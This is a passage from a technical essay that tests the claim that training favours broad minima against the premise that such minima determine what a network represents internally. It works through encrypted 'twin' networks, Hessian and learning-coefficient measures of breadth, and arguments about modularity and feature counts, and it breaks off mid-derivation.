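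W₂G⁻¹GW₁x = W₂W₁x.

The two networks give the same output for every possible input, so no measure of performance can distinguish them. Conant and Ashby considered a similar pair in 1970, when they included one black box that decodes the output of another among the relations that might count as isomorphism.

In the simplest case, W₁ and W₂ are both the 2 × 2 identity matrix, and the network just copies two numbers. For the input (3, 4), its representation is also (3, 4). One twin uses the stretch G = diag(10, 0.1), which multiplies the first number by 10 and the second by 0.1, so its representation is (30, 0.4). Another uses a rotation of about 53 degrees, the matrix with rows (0.6, −0.8) and (0.8, 0.6), so its representation is (−1.4, 4.8). In both twins, the second layer undoes the change and returns (3, 4).

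A fixed weighted sum of the units still recovers the first input number from either twin. In the stretched twin it is 0.1 times the first unit, and in the rotated twin it is 0.6 times the first unit plus 0.8 times the second. The rotation preserves every distance between representations, but the stretch doesn't. The inputs (1, 0) and (0, 50) are at distances 1 and 50 from (0, 0), but in the stretched twin these distances become 10 and 5, so the order reverses. The stretched twin has one unit for each input number, while each unit of the rotated twin mixes both. The stretch also changes how sharply the loss curves around the network's parameters, which will matter for the argument from broad minima.

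Most networks have a nonlinear step between their layers, which limits the choice of G. A common one replaces negative numbers with zero, so it would turn the −1.4 in the rotated twin into 0, and the second layer could no longer recover the input. Stretching by positive factors and reordering the units still work with this step, but other recodings generally need extra layers.

With extra layers, networks that behave identically can differ much more internally. Suppose a network stores a number from 0 to 1,023 as ten binary digits. A scrambler flips all ten digits if the count of ones is odd and leaves them alone if it is even. Flipping ten digits turns an odd number of ones into another odd number, so running the scrambler again restores the original. But changing any single digit of the original changes nine of the ten digits in the scrambled version. For example, 510 is 0111111110, which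 has eight ones and stays the same, while 511 is 0111111111, which has nine ones and becomes 1000000000.

The scrambled code contains all the information in the number. Yet if every number is equally likely, no weighted sum of the code's digits estimates the number better than always guessing the average, and no single unit carries information about any digit of the original. A fairly small nonlinear calculation could still undo this scrambler. A modern cipher with its key built into the weights would make the code practically unreadable to anyone without the key, and the network would perform just as well.

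Judged by the three strengths of representation in the previous section, with linear read-out and distances listed separately, the twins of these copying networks compare as follows:

| Twin | Information | Linear read-out | Distances | Separate unit for each quantity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation | Kept | Kept | Kept | Lost |
| Stretch | Kept | Kept | Distorted | Kept |
| Nonlinear scrambler | Kept | Lost | Lost | Lost |

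Premise 1 is therefore true as a claim about which networks exist. How often training produces such networks is a separate question, but there is some reason to think that learners adopt arbitrary codes when nothing discourages them. In the AXRP interview, Filan described Jakob Foerster's work on how separately trained agents can cooperate. Foerster worries that bots which learn by playing with copies of themselves will settle on odd private signals, such as a particular jiggle of the arms. Two teams could then score equally well on their own but fail when their members play together. A code between two layers of a single network doesn't affect cooperation with other agents in this way, so selecting for performance discourages it even less.

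### The lookup table

An encrypted twin does the same calculation as the original network in a disguised form, but a lookup table only stores each input beside the right answer and finds the row that matches. On a finite set of inputs, the table can reproduce any behaviour perfectly, so optimal performance doesn't rule it out. Real networks can do something similar. Filan mentioned in the same interview that image networks can learn to match random pixels to random labels perfectly, which they have to do by memorising because there is no pattern to find. They take a bit longer to do this than to learn real images.

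Harwood (2025), in *Ruling Out Lookup Tables*, worked out what else we need to know to exclude a table. His answer is the length of the program. A program that adds one to a number has the same length however many numbers we test it on, but a table needs a row for every number it gets right. Harwood allows the table to compress its entries by giving short codes to common ones. Suppose it has m entries, counting inputs and outputs separately, and entry i appears nᵢ times. The best code for entry i then has log₂(m/nᵢ) bits, and the whole table needs at least

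Σ nᵢ log₂(m/nᵢ) = m · H(P) bits,

where H(P) is the entropy of the distribution that gives entry i the probability nᵢ/m.

His example is a program one million bits long that appears to add a thousand zeros to the end of any string. If all the inputs and outputs in the test are different, a table of m entries needs at least m log₂ m bits, which reaches a million when m is about 63,000. Half of those entries are inputs, so about 31,500 correct answers are enough to rule out a table. A function with only two possible answers requires more correct answers, because repeated outputs take fewer bits to store. If "yes" and "no" are equally common, the same formula gives about 53,500.

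This bound shows only that the program is not a pure table. The program might still compute a different function that agrees with the expected one on every tested input, or it might contain a smaller table. Harwood considers a program that squares the last digit of a number by finding the remainder on division by 10 and looking up its square in a ten-row table. He counts this as computing the function, because finding the remainder already captures something important about it. Many different numbers leave the same remainder, so the ten rows can't be a compressed list of all the inputs. A commenter suggested counting distinct outputs instead, and Harwood agreed that this would be the relevant limit for ruling out tables used anywhere in the program.

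Learning from finite data also rules out tables if we score the learner on new inputs, because a table built from training examples has no row for an input that wasn't among them. For the coin of unknown bias, a table built from a million training batches of 1,000 flips would have no row for about 99.7 per cent of new batches. Harwood makes a similar point about language models, which can receive more sentences than they have room to store.

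Neither assumption does much to rule out encrypted networks. An encrypted network performs exactly as well on new inputs as its unencrypted twin. The scrambler also adds the same amount to the program's length however many inputs we test, so a bound that grows with the number of inputs won't exclude it. Requiring the fewest possible parameters would exclude the scrambler, because its extra layers contribute nothing to the output. But that requirement would not exclude the rotated twin, which has exactly as many parameters as the original network.

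## What a broad minimum is and whether training finds one

According to Premise 2, selection favours broad optima, where small changes to the parameters have little effect on performance. If a network had one parameter, we could plot the loss and see how wide the minimum is. Real networks have far more parameters, and a minimum can be wide in some directions and narrow in others, so researchers have to choose how to summarise its shape. Different summaries can rank the same two minima in opposite orders, and several give a network and its encrypted twin the same score.

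### Measures of breadth

Most measures use the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the parameters. Its eigenvalues at a minimum are the curvatures of the loss along a set of perpendicular directions. A large eigenvalue means that the loss rises steeply in that direction, and a zero eigenvalue means that the loss is flat there, at least to second order. These are the measures in common use:

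- The trace of the Hessian is the sum of its eigenvalues. If we add a little independent noise to every parameter, the expected rise in the loss is about half the trace times the variance of the noise.
- The determinant of the Hessian is the product of its eigenvalues. Around an isolated minimum, the low-loss region is roughly an ellipsoid, and its volume is inversely proportional to the square root of the determinant.
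- Worst-case sharpness is the largest rise in the loss within a fixed distance of the minimum. For short distances it depends on the largest eigenvalue alone.
- Low-loss volume is the volume of the connected region around the minimum where the loss stays within some tolerance.
- The learning coefficient describes how fast the low-loss volume shrinks as the tolerance shrinks. A lower coefficient means a broader minimum.

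Interest in breadth began with an argument about simplicity. At a flat minimum, we can round the parameters coarsely without losing performance, so we need fewer bits to describe the network. *Sharpness-Aware Hybrid Model Learning for Architecture-Agnostic Parameter Estimation* (2026) traces the idea to work from the 1990s, including a 1997 paper by Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber. They thought a short description also required the minimum to be equally flat for each parameter.

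### The curvature of the twins

We can calculate these measures for the copying networks of the previous section, whose two layers multiply to give the identity matrix. Suppose the two inputs are whitened, meaning that they are uncorrelated and each has a mean square of 1, and let the loss be half the average squared error. All three networks copy their inputs perfectly. When a network fits every example exactly, the trace under this loss is the average squared length of the gradient of the output with respect to the parameters, summed over the outputs if there are several. *Do Flatter Minima Drive Better Generalization?* (Harwani, 2026) uses this identity.

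A small change to an entry of W₁ reaches the output through one column of W₂ and in proportion to one input number. Squaring these effects, adding them up and averaging over inputs gives d_in|W₂|², where d_in is the number of inputs and |W|² is the sum of the squared entries of W. A change to an entry of W₂ affects one output in proportion to one unit of the representation, which gives |W₁|² for each of the d_out outputs. So

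Tr H = d_in|W₂|² + d_out|W₁|².

Each layer of the plain network has squared entries that sum to 2, so its trace is 2 × 2 + 2 × 2 = 8. In the stretched twin, the squared entries of each layer sum to 10² + 0.1² = 100.01, so its trace is 400.04. Rotating a layer doesn't change the sum of its squared entries, so the rotated twin also has a trace of 8. Random noise of a given small size therefore does about 50 times as much damage to the stretched twin as to the other two.

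Choosing the broadest minimum by this measure rules out the stretched network but not the rotated one. No network that copies its inputs can have a trace below 8. *The Inductive Bias of Flatness Regularization for Deep Matrix Factorization* (2023) reports that the smallest trace two layers can reach depends only on the product of their weight matrices, and equals a rescaled sum of that product's singular values. For the copying task, the networks that reach this minimum are exactly the plain one and its rotations and reflections.

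The largest eigenvalue gives the same result here. It is 2 for the plain and rotated networks and 200 for the stretched one. Moving the plain network's parameters by a distance of 0.1 raises the loss by about 0.01 at most. Moving the stretched network's parameters by the same distance can raise the loss by 1, which is the loss of a network that always outputs zero. *On the geometry of flat minima* (2025) gives a general rule for two layers: the largest eigenvalue is as small as possible exactly when neither layer can lengthen a vector by a factor greater than the square root of the largest factor for the whole network. For copying, that limit is 1, but each layer of the stretched network lengthens some vectors tenfold.

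But the largest eigenvalue is a looser constraint than the trace. *Sharpness of Minima in Deep Matrix Factorization* (2025) points out that the layers of a flat two-layer network need not be fully balanced. Suppose a network multiplies its first input by 100 and leaves its second unchanged. Its two layers can split the second input's factor of 1 evenly, as 1 × 1, or unevenly, as 10 × 0.1. The largest eigenvalue is the same either way, because the factor of 100 already sets it, but the trace is higher for the uneven split.

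The determinant is zero for all three networks. Each has eight parameters but has to satisfy only four equations to copy its input, one for each entry of W₂W₁. The parameters can therefore move in four directions without changing the loss, and moving in these directions changes the recoding G. So at least four eigenvalues are zero, which makes the determinant, the product of all the eigenvalues, zero. This happens whenever we can recode a layer continuously without changing the output, so the determinant is useless for comparing a network with its encrypted twins. Multiplying only the nonzero eigenvalues gives 16 for the plain network and about 40,000 for the stretched one, so a cross-section of the low-loss valley is about 50 times smaller at the stretched twin.

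Low-loss volume doesn't distinguish the three networks either. We can change G gradually from the identity to the stretch or the rotation without raising the loss, so all three networks are in the same connected region. That region has infinite volume, by an argument in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh et al., 2017).

### What singular learning theory adds

Flat directions are normal in neural networks. Singular learning theory, which the statistician Sumio Watanabe developed, is the study of statistical models that have them. Its basic quantity is the volume V(ε) of parameters whose loss is within ε of the minimum. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, a survey written for mathematicians, gives the general form for small ε:

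V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (log 1/ε)^(m−1).

The exponent λ is the learning coefficient, and m is a whole number that has a much smaller effect. If the Hessian has no zero eigenvalues, λ is half the number of parameters, and flat directions make it smaller.

A forum comment discussed below uses the loss L = w^(2k), with a single parameter w. The loss is below ε when |w| is below ε^(1/(2k)), so the learning coefficient is 1/(2k). For ε = 0.0001, the half-width of the valley is 0.01 for k = 1, 0.1 for k = 2, and about 0.22 for k = 3. The second derivative at the minimum is zero for both k = 2 and k = 3, so the Hessian cannot distinguish them, but the learning coefficient drops from 1/4 to 1/6.

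The theory is more necessary when valleys cross. In Levine's example, L = a²b², the loss is zero along both axes. The region with loss below ε has an area of order ε^(1/2) log(1/ε), so λ is 1/2, the same as for w² alone, although there are now two parameters. The commenter set L = w₁⁴w₂⁶ as an exercise. Its λ is 1/6, because the flatter factor, w₂⁶, dominates.

The learning coefficient is a rate, so it doesn't determine how wide a valley is at any particular tolerance. For example, 10⁸w⁴ has a lower coefficient than w², but at a tolerance of 0.0001 its half-width is 0.001, a tenth of that of w². It is wider only at tolerances below 10⁻⁸. Hoogland (2025) makes the related point in a talk, *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, that the word "broader" can mislead people about what the coefficient measures.

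For the copying networks, λ is 2 in all three cases. The loss is flat in four of the eight directions and rises quadratically in the other four, each of which adds one half to λ. The plain network and its twin must have the same λ because the recoding G maps a small neighbourhood of one smoothly onto a neighbourhood of the other. The map can change volumes by a constant factor, but it can't change the exponent.

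| Measure | Plain | Stretched | Rotated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hessian trace | 8 | 400.04 | 8 |
| Largest Hessian eigenvalue | 2 | 200 | 2 |
| Hessian determinant | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Low-loss volume | Infinite | Infinite | Infinite |
| Learning coefficient | 2 | 2 | 2 |

So the measure with the best theory behind it permits both the stretch and the rotation. It could still penalize a scrambler that needs extra layers, because those layers add parameters that must take particular values, but finding out would require calculating or estimating the coefficient.

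The learning coefficient is hard to compute exactly. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) derives only upper bounds for small networks, and was motivated partly by an earlier bound that was sometimes far from the known value. For larger networks, researchers estimate a local version of the coefficient by sampling parameters near the trained ones. The result can depend on how far out they sample. According to *Almost Bayesian* (2025), enlarging the neighbourhood can lower the coefficient but never raise it. *From Global to Local* (2025) tests such estimates on deep linear networks, which are similar to the copying networks but have more layers.

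The forum post *Why I stopped being into basin broadness* argues against the whole approach. It splits the Hessian into two parts. One combines the second derivatives of the loss with respect to the outputs with the Jacobian, the table of how much each output changes when each parameter changes. The other depends on the remaining error and vanishes when the network fits the data exactly. The writer considers the derivatives of the loss boring because they mostly reflect how far the outputs are from their targets. In the writer's view, that leaves the Jacobian as the interesting part, and one may as well study it directly. The Jacobian is already the core of the neural tangent kernel, a standard tool for modelling how networks generalise.

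The twins support this, since their traces came entirely from their Jacobians. But the kernel wouldn't help detect the rotation either, because it is the same for the plain and rotated networks.

The comment defending singular learning theory called the intuition about broad basins "broadly correct", with heavy caveats. On this view, the mistake was to rely on second derivatives, which don't distinguish w⁴ from w⁶ at the minimum, and the learning coefficient corrects this. That is a good answer to the problem with the Hessian, but not to the post's other complaint. The learning coefficient is also a single number, so it discards the information about which outputs respond to which parameters, and a conjecture about representations needs that kind of information.

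### The rescaling objection

The best-known objection to flatness comes from Dinh and colleagues, who consider networks that replace negative numbers with zero between layers. Multiplying the first layer of such a network by a positive number α and dividing the second by α changes the curvature but leaves the output the same for every input. The first layer's part of the Hessian is divided by α², and the second layer's part is multiplied by α². In the plain copying network, α = 10 raises the trace from 8 to 400.04, the same value as for the stretched twin.

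Dinh and colleagues prove that any minimum with a non-zero Hessian has an equivalent whose largest Hessian eigenvalue is as large as we like. We can also increase worst-case sharpness by shrinking the first layer until it lies within the fixed distance of zero, because the neighbourhood then contains a network that ignores its input. They conclude that flatness alone cannot explain generalisation, since networks with identical outputs generalise equally well however sharp their minima are.

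They also consider more drastic changes of coordinates. If we describe the same family of networks with different parameters, a sharp minimum can become a flat one. So any claim about breadth has to specify which parameters it uses.

Several replies use measures that rescaling doesn't affect. *Rényi Sharpness* (2025) proposes a measure based on the entropy of the Hessian's eigenvalues, which stays the same when we rescale whole layers. Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?*, multiply each parameter's curvature by its squared size before summing, so that each perturbation is relative to the weight it changes. Shoham and Mor-Yosef (2025), in *Flatness After All?*, use a soft version of the Hessian's rank, which roughly counts the directions with appreciable curvature. They show that it captures the expected generalisation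 gap in large samples if the network's confidence is well calibrated and its errors are unrelated to certain derivatives of its outputs.

These replies are reasonable for predicting generalisation, but they give up the property of breadth that Wentworth's conjecture needs. Breadth can constrain a representation only if it distinguishes between networks that compute the same function, and the repaired measures are attractive because they distinguish less. Cheng and colleagues' version of the trace is 4 for the plain network, the stretched twin and the rotated twin. A measure that depended only on the function would assign the same breadth to every encrypted twin, leaving no difference for premise 4 to rely on.

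The objection therefore weakens premise 2 less than it weakens the claim that flat minima generalise. Gradient descent also depends on the choice of parameters, so rescaling a layer changes the path training takes. Depending on how training works, it could be more likely to find the plain network than the stretched one, even though the two generalise equally well.

### Why training might prefer breadth

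*Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) distinguishes two hypotheses that people often treat as one. The flat minima hypothesis is that minima generalise better when changing their parameters has little effect on the loss. The volume hypothesis is that gradient descent tends to find minima with large volumes. Premise 2 is close to the volume hypothesis, and it could be true even if the flat minima hypothesis were false.

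One mechanism is gradient noise. Stochastic gradient descent computes each step from a different batch of data, so the steps vary. In a narrow minimum, a small variation raises the loss a lot and can push the parameters out, but in a broad one it barely changes the loss. Kucharavy, Guerraoui and Dolamic (2023), in *Evolutionary Algorithms in the Light of SGD*, describe this as the usual explanation for why training would end in flat minima.

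However, the noise depends on the error. When a network fits every example exactly, as the copying networks do, the gradient for each example is zero and so is the noise. The noise returns when the parameters move off the valley floor, so it can still make a sharp minimum unstable. But it will not push a network that has settled on the floor towards a flatter part of it.

A large step size can also keep gradient descent from settling at a sharp minimum. Near a minimum with curvature h, a gradient step of size η multiplies the distance from the minimum by 1 − ηh. If h is greater than 2/η, each step overshoots the minimum by more than the last. The largest curvature is 2 at the plain and rotated copying networks and 200 at the stretched twin, so gradient descent can settle at the first two with any step size below 1, but at the stretched twin only with a step size below 0.01. At a step size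 of 0.1, it would move away from the stretched twin after the slightest disturbance.

The step size therefore sets an upper limit on the curvature. Below that limit, finite steps still slightly favour broad minima. Gradient descent behaves roughly as if the loss included a small penalty on the squared length of the gradient, proportional to the step size. Gradients tend to be larger where the valley is steep, so the penalty is larger there too. It is zero on the valley floor, so it can affect training on the way down but cannot move a network that has already settled.

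If the steps are infinitely small, both the ceiling and the penalty disappear. Gradient descent then conserves the imbalance between the layers, W₂ᵀW₂ − W₁W₁ᵀ, which *On the geometry of flat minima* connects with flatness. The imbalance is zero for the plain and rotated networks and has entries of about −100 and 100 for the stretched twin. Training that starts from small random weights begins with almost no imbalance, so it would never reach the stretched twin, while training that started with the twin's imbalance would keep it. In this limit, the starting point determines which of these networks training can reach, and breadth has no influence. Finite steps reduce the imbalance while the network still makes errors, but this can be very slow. In a network that copies one number through a single unit, each step multiplies the imbalance by 1 − η²e², where η is the step size and e is how far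 the product of the two weights is from 1. With a step size of 0.005 and an e of 1, a step removes only 0.0025 per cent of the imbalance.

Many training runs also use weight decay, which shrinks the parameters slightly at each step. For the copying networks, the trace is exactly twice the sum of the squared parameters, so weight decay directly favours the broad networks. In some simple networks, theorists can combine batch noise and step size into a similar correction to the loss, which they call the entropic loss.

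The Bayesian account rests on volume. A Bayesian learner starts with a probability distribution over parameters and reweights it by how well each setting fits the data, so a region gains probability both by fitting well and by being large. For n examples, the score of a region is approximately

nL + λ log n,

where L is the lowest loss in the region and λ is its learning coefficient. The learner favours the region with the lower score. Among regions with equal loss, it favours the one with the lower learning coefficient, which *Patterning* (2026) calls internal model selection.

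The balance between breadth and loss depends on the amount of data. Suppose one region's loss is 0.01 higher per example, but its learning coefficient is 5 lower. The learner favors that region until n reaches about 4,200, then switches to the region that fits better. This makes premise 2 precise by specifying how much extra loss a given gain in breadth can offset. With enough data, even a small difference in loss outweighs breadth.

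Gradient descent, though, follows a single path from a starting point and doesn't sample from this distribution. Hoogland acknowledges that the theory replaces stochastic gradient descent with an idealised Bayesian process, and that researchers have to check its predictions against real networks. Levine calls it "a central open question" whether the theory predicts the solutions that gradient descent selects. The leading terms also don't distinguish the twins, because their losses and learning coefficients are equal. The 50-fold difference in cross-section adds only a constant of about 4 to the stretched twin's score, which doesn't grow with more data.

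Wentworth intended premise 2 to cover evolution as well. Kucharavy and colleagues prove that when the steps are small and the population is large, the update in a simple class of evolutionary algorithms approaches a step of stochastic gradient descent. This supports treating the two as similar processes, but the stability ceiling does not constrain training in the limit of small steps. They also suggest that flatness has more to do with redundancy, meaning that a network recognises the same feature in several ways, than with generalisation. If so, breadth would be evidence about a network's internal structure, but not necessarily about which features it has learned.

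### Whether breadth predicts generalisation

Most experiments on breadth test whether it predicts generalisation. A network and its encrypted twin generalise equally well, so these experiments cannot show directly that training is more likely to find one than the other. They bear on premise 2 through a common inference that training probably finds flat minima, because trained networks and flat minima both generalise. This inference works only if sharp minima generalise badly.

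Theory favours flatness in some settings. *Flat minima generalize for low-rank matrix recovery* (2022) shows that, under suitable statistical assumptions, the flattest solutions exactly recover a hidden low-rank matrix from limited measurements. Proofs for neural networks are much more limited. *Flatness and Generalization* (2026) lists only two-layer networks and diagonal networks among the settings where theorists have bounded the generalisation of all sufficiently stable minima.

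Experimental evidence linking sharpness to poor generalisation is mixed. In *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2023) found that even measures immune to rescaling were not good indicators of generalisation in modern settings. Sharpness sometimes correlated with poor generalisation among similar image networks, but the correlation disappeared when they compared all the models together. In *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima*, Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams (2025) found that tightening the boundary between two classes in artificial tasks could increase sharpness even when the networks generalised perfectly, so a sharp minimum is not necessarily a sign of memorising.

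Cheng and colleagues are more positive. They start from a study by Jiang and colleagues, which tested more than 40 measures on over 10,000 networks. In that study, two formulas that combined sharpness with the size of the weights had rank correlations with generalisation of only 0.360 and 0.398, where 1 is perfect agreement. Cheng and colleagues suspected that the formulas were the problem, so they kept sharpness and complexity separate. They compared pairs of networks in which one was both flatter and less complex, and counted how often that network still had the larger gap between training loss and test loss.

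The size of the perturbation mattered a great deal. For one image network without normalisation layers, combining the Hessian trace with the size of the weights gave a prediction that failed in 49.5 per cent of pairs, no better than chance. Replacing the trace with the average rise in loss under noise about half as large as each weight reduced the failure rate to 3.4 per cent. For another network, the rate fell from 61 per cent to 3 per cent. This suggests that many earlier studies measured breadth at too small a scale. It should also concern anyone who relies on the learning coefficient, which is defined in the limit as the tolerance goes to zero.

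*TuneAhead* (2026) also uses finite perturbations. It predicts how well a language model will perform after fine-tuning, partly from how much the loss rises on average when noise is added to the parameters after a short trial run. It avoids the Hessian trace because estimates of it are unstable and take a lot of compute for large models.

Two details limit how much Cheng and colleagues' result can support the conjecture. First, their most reliable measure of complexity was the size of the network's outputs, which is the same for every encrypted twin. With this measure, the plain trace already failed in only 4.1 per cent of pairs on the first network. Second, on one architecture, every combination they tried had a failure rate of more than a quarter.

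The evidence above is correlational. Harwani tested whether flatness causes generalisation by studying grokking, in which a network memorises its training data and only much later learns the general rule. Harwani trained small transformers on addition modulo 97 or 113, using 30 per cent of the possible pairs of numbers. Some runs used sharpness-aware minimisation, which reduces the highest loss in a small neighbourhood of the parameters instead of the loss at a single point. This method produced the flattest networks in the study, but none of the 180 runs that used it without weight decay learned the rule. Of the 200 runs with weight decay, with or without sharpness-aware minimisation, 99 per cent learned it. Adding sharpness-aware minimisation to weight decay made the networks learn the rule up to four times sooner, measured in passes through the data.

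Harwani also constructs a case in which the trace can't be used to distinguish memorising from generalising. The inputs are strings of d numbers, each 1 or −1, and the right answer is the product of the first two. The memorising network has a separate unit for each training example. The generalising network has a unit for each pattern of the first few numbers, so it also gives the right answer on new strings. In both networks exactly one unit responds to each training example, and the traces are equal.

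For strings of ten numbers and 100 training examples, with all the scales set to 1, the memorising network and the simplest generalising one both have a trace of 12. The squared weights sum to 9,200 in the memorising network and 16 in the generalising one, so weight decay strongly favours the general rule. The largest eigenvalue is 0.12 for the memorising network, whose curvature spreads evenly over 100 directions, and at least 1 for the generalising one, because many examples share each unit. Gradient descent would therefore leave the general rule at a smaller step size than it would leave the memorising solution.

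In the experiments, too, weight decay led to sharper networks. For a one-layer transformer adding modulo 113, the largest Hessian eigenvalue averaged about 0.055 with weight decay and 0.002 without any regularisation, but only the networks with weight decay had learned the rule. Some of this difference may come from confidence, since under the loss Harwani used, curvature falls as a network becomes more confident in its correct answers, and without weight decay nothing stops the weights from growing. Either way, a lower Hessian eigenvalue did not identify the networks that had learned the rule. Premise 2 is better supported as a claim about the stretched twin, which a large step size, weight decay or an ordinary starting point would each exclude, than as a general rule that training finds the broadest minimum.

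## Arguments from broad minima to the content of representations

Even if training favours broad minima, this helps the conjecture only if those minima have something in common internally, as premise 4 claims. One argument for the premise concludes that broad solutions are modular, another that they compute few independent features, and another that they keep little information about their inputs. A good test of each argument is whether it would rule out an encrypted twin.

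### Modularity

Wentworth argued in October 2021 that broad optima should be modular. The parts of a modular system exchange little information, so most of the parameters inside a part can affect the rest only through a narrow interface. Suppose a part has 1,000 parameters and passes a single number to the rest. For any one input, we can slightly change the parameters in 999 independent directions without changing that number. Wentworth concluded that many parameter changes in a modular system are harmless, and that its optimum is therefore broad.

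The count is right for one input, but the part has to pass on the right value for every input. 1,000 sufficiently different training inputs could impose 1,000 conditions on 1,000 parameters, leaving no free directions. The argument also lacks a comparison between modular and tangled systems. Keeping every interface fixed is one way to keep the output fixed, but a tangled system with as many parameters may have just as many other ways to do so.

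Wentworth gave a second version, which he called more questionable. Most single-parameter changes in a modular system damage only one module, so a system that can survive the loss of a module will survive most changes. He supported this with a calculation for two parameters. Let the Hessian have diagonal entries a and c, and let b be the interaction term, which measures how much changing one parameter alters the effect of changing the other. The determinant is

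ac − b².

The determinant is largest when b is zero. Wentworth took a large determinant to mean a broad peak, and concluded that breadth favours parameters that don't interact. He extended the argument to modules by treating each one as a block of parameters.

A commenter pointed out that a large determinant means a narrow peak. With diagonal entries of 2, an interaction of 0 gives a determinant of 4, and an interaction of 1.9 gives 0.39. The volume of the low-loss region is proportional to the determinant to the power −1/2, so the region is about 3.2 times larger with the interaction. The interaction lets one parameter compensate for the other. When the two move in opposite directions, the curvature is only 0.1, so the low-loss region extends far in that direction.

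Wentworth replied that it was "embarrassingly plausible" that he had made a sign error and the argument was exactly wrong. He had been picturing a round peak as broad and a long, thin one as narrow, and he suspected the diagonal entries were the wrong things to hold fixed. A commenter suggested using the inverse of the Hessian, whose determinant is large when the minimum is broad. If we hold the diagonal entries of the inverse fixed, the region is indeed largest when the interactions are zero.

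The algebra of this repair is correct, but the result depends on which width we hold fixed. A diagonal entry of the Hessian determines how far we can move one parameter while the others stay still, whereas a diagonal entry of the inverse determines how far we can move it while the others adjust to compensate. If we hold the second width fixed in the example, the interacting region becomes 3.2 times smaller than the non-interacting one instead of 3.2 times larger. The argument doesn't show that training holds either width fixed, so the repair doesn't establish that broad minima are modular.

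Other measures of breadth give different answers. The trace does not depend on interactions. The largest eigenvalue rises from 2 to 3.9 when we add the interaction, so gradient descent needs a step size below about 0.51 to converge, rather than below 1. Wentworth's conclusion therefore has some support if training favours broad minima because of the step size, but none if it favours them because of their volume.

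Biology may not fit the argument well either. Another comment on Wentworth's post pointed out that body plans seem to be modular so that a small mutation can make a large but viable change, such as adding a whole body segment. That is nearly the opposite of confining mutations to a module where they have no effect. There is separate evidence that modularity can evolve when goals change, but it concerns robustness to the environment.

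Even a sound argument for modularity would leave much of premise 4 unproved, because two modules could pass an encrypted message through a narrow interface as easily as a plain one if the receiving module decrypts it.

### Few independent features

Wentworth's calculation took the entries of the Hessian as given. McDougall, Avery and Bushnaq (2022), in *Basin broadness depends on the size and number of orthogonal features*, asked what those entries say about the network's computation. They assume that the network has one output f and fits every training example perfectly. Differentiating the total loss twice splits the Hessian into the same two parts as in the previous section:

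H_jk = Σ l″(f) · (∂f/∂θ_j)(∂f/∂θ_k) + Σ l′(f) · ∂²f/∂θ_j∂θ_k,

where l is the loss on one example, θ_j and θ_k are parameters, and the sums run over the training data. The second part again vanishes because the fit is perfect. For squared error, l″ is a constant. What remains is the sum, over the data, of the products of the output's derivatives.

Each derivative ∂f/∂θ_j is a function of the input, and McDougall and colleagues treat these functions as the network's features. The inner product of two features is the sum of their products over the training inputs, and the features are orthogonal if it is zero. The eigenvectors of the Hessian correspond to combinations of features that are orthogonal to one another, and the eigenvalues give their sizes. A large feature makes the minimum narrow in one direction. A zero eigenvalue means that the network has fewer independent features than parameters,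 which leaves a flat direction.

Their example is f(x) = θ₀ + θ₁x + θ₂cos x, whose features are 1, x and cos x. Suppose the training inputs are 0, π/2 and π. On these three inputs cos x equals 1 − 2x/π, so we can raise θ₂ and compensate with the other two parameters without changing any output. The network has only two independent features on this data, and the minimum has a flat direction. If we add the input 2π, cos x no longer equals 1 − 2x/π on every input, and the flat direction disappears. So the number of independent features depends on the training data as well as the network.

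McDougall and colleagues infer that losing information about the input tends to broaden a minimum, because features that depend on the same parts of the input are more likely to be redundant. This is the most promising link to abstraction in their post. The effect is only a tendency, because many independent functions can depend on the same part of an input, as x and cos x do.

A commenter objected that they had simply defined a feature as a derivative. In the example the derivatives are familiar functions, but only because f is linear in its parameters. Bushnaq replied that by a feature he means what interpretability researchers usually mean, the activity of a unit or combination of units as a function of the input. In a deep network, the derivatives describe the network we would get by approximating it near the minimum with one big linear layer. He agreed that this description can't be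 quite accurate away from the minimum, and called the result "just a suggestive hint" about how to define independent computations. The commenter also objected to the assumption of a single output, but later decided that this mattered less.

The derivation is sound within its assumptions, but it constrains the number and size of a network's features, not which features the network has. Among the copying networks, for example, the plain network and its rotated twin each have four orthogonal features of size 2. The stretched twin also has four, with sizes of 200, 100.01, 100.01 and 0.02. By this measure, as by the trace, the stretched network is less broad than the plain one, and the rotated network is just as broad.

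McDougall and colleagues proposed describing each layer by combinations of its units that are orthogonal over the training data. They hoped each combination would represent one understandable thing, even where single units respond to several unrelated things. In the copying networks, where the inputs are whitened, every rotation of the layer is already orthogonal, so the method does not favor the original inputs over any mixture of them. When the inputs have unequal variances, the method does pick out particular combinations, but the ones that vary most need not be natural abstractions.

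The result counts more strongly against the nonlinear scrambler. Adding linear layers to a copying network doesn't add independent features, because the output still depends only on the product of the layers. Small changes to a scrambler's weights would generally alter the output in ways that depend on the parity of the digits, which the plain network never computes. These dependences are extra features, so the minimum should be narrower. A scrambler could avoid some of this penalty if its units saturate, so that small changes to their weights have no effect. Bushnaq himself thought the work was far from supporting concrete claims about what selection favours.

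### From information in the weights to information in the representation

*Emergence of Invariance and Disentanglement in Deep Representations* (Achille and Soatto, 2017) gives the most direct argument from flatness to content. They argue that the weights at a flat minimum hold little information, and that such weights can pass on only a limited amount of information about the input.

They begin with the properties that a good representation z of an input x should have for a task y, such as naming the digit in an image. The representation is sufficient if it keeps all the information that the input provides about the task. It is minimal if no other sufficient representation keeps less information about the input. A nuisance n is anything that affects the input but is independent of the task, such as clutter drawn over the digit. For a sufficient representation,

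I(z; n) ≤ I(z; x) − I(x; y),

where I is mutual information. If ten digits are equally common and always identifiable, naming one takes about 3.3 bits. A sufficient representation that keeps 5 bits about the image can therefore keep at most 1.7 bits about the clutter. Reducing the total forces out the nuisances.

To measure the information in the weights, Achille and Soatto ask how precisely we need to store them. They imagine multiplying each weight w_i by random noise of mean 1, whose variance is close to α_i when α_i is small. The more noise a weight tolerates, the fewer bits it needs, and up to a constant the total information is at most −½ Σ log α_i. Near a minimum, the noise raises the loss by about α_i w_i² H_ii for each weight, where H_ii is that weight's diagonal entry in the Hessian. If β is the price of information in units of loss, the best compromise is

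α_i = β / (2w_i² H_ii).

A low curvature allows more noise. Substituting this into the total and simplifying gives the upper bound

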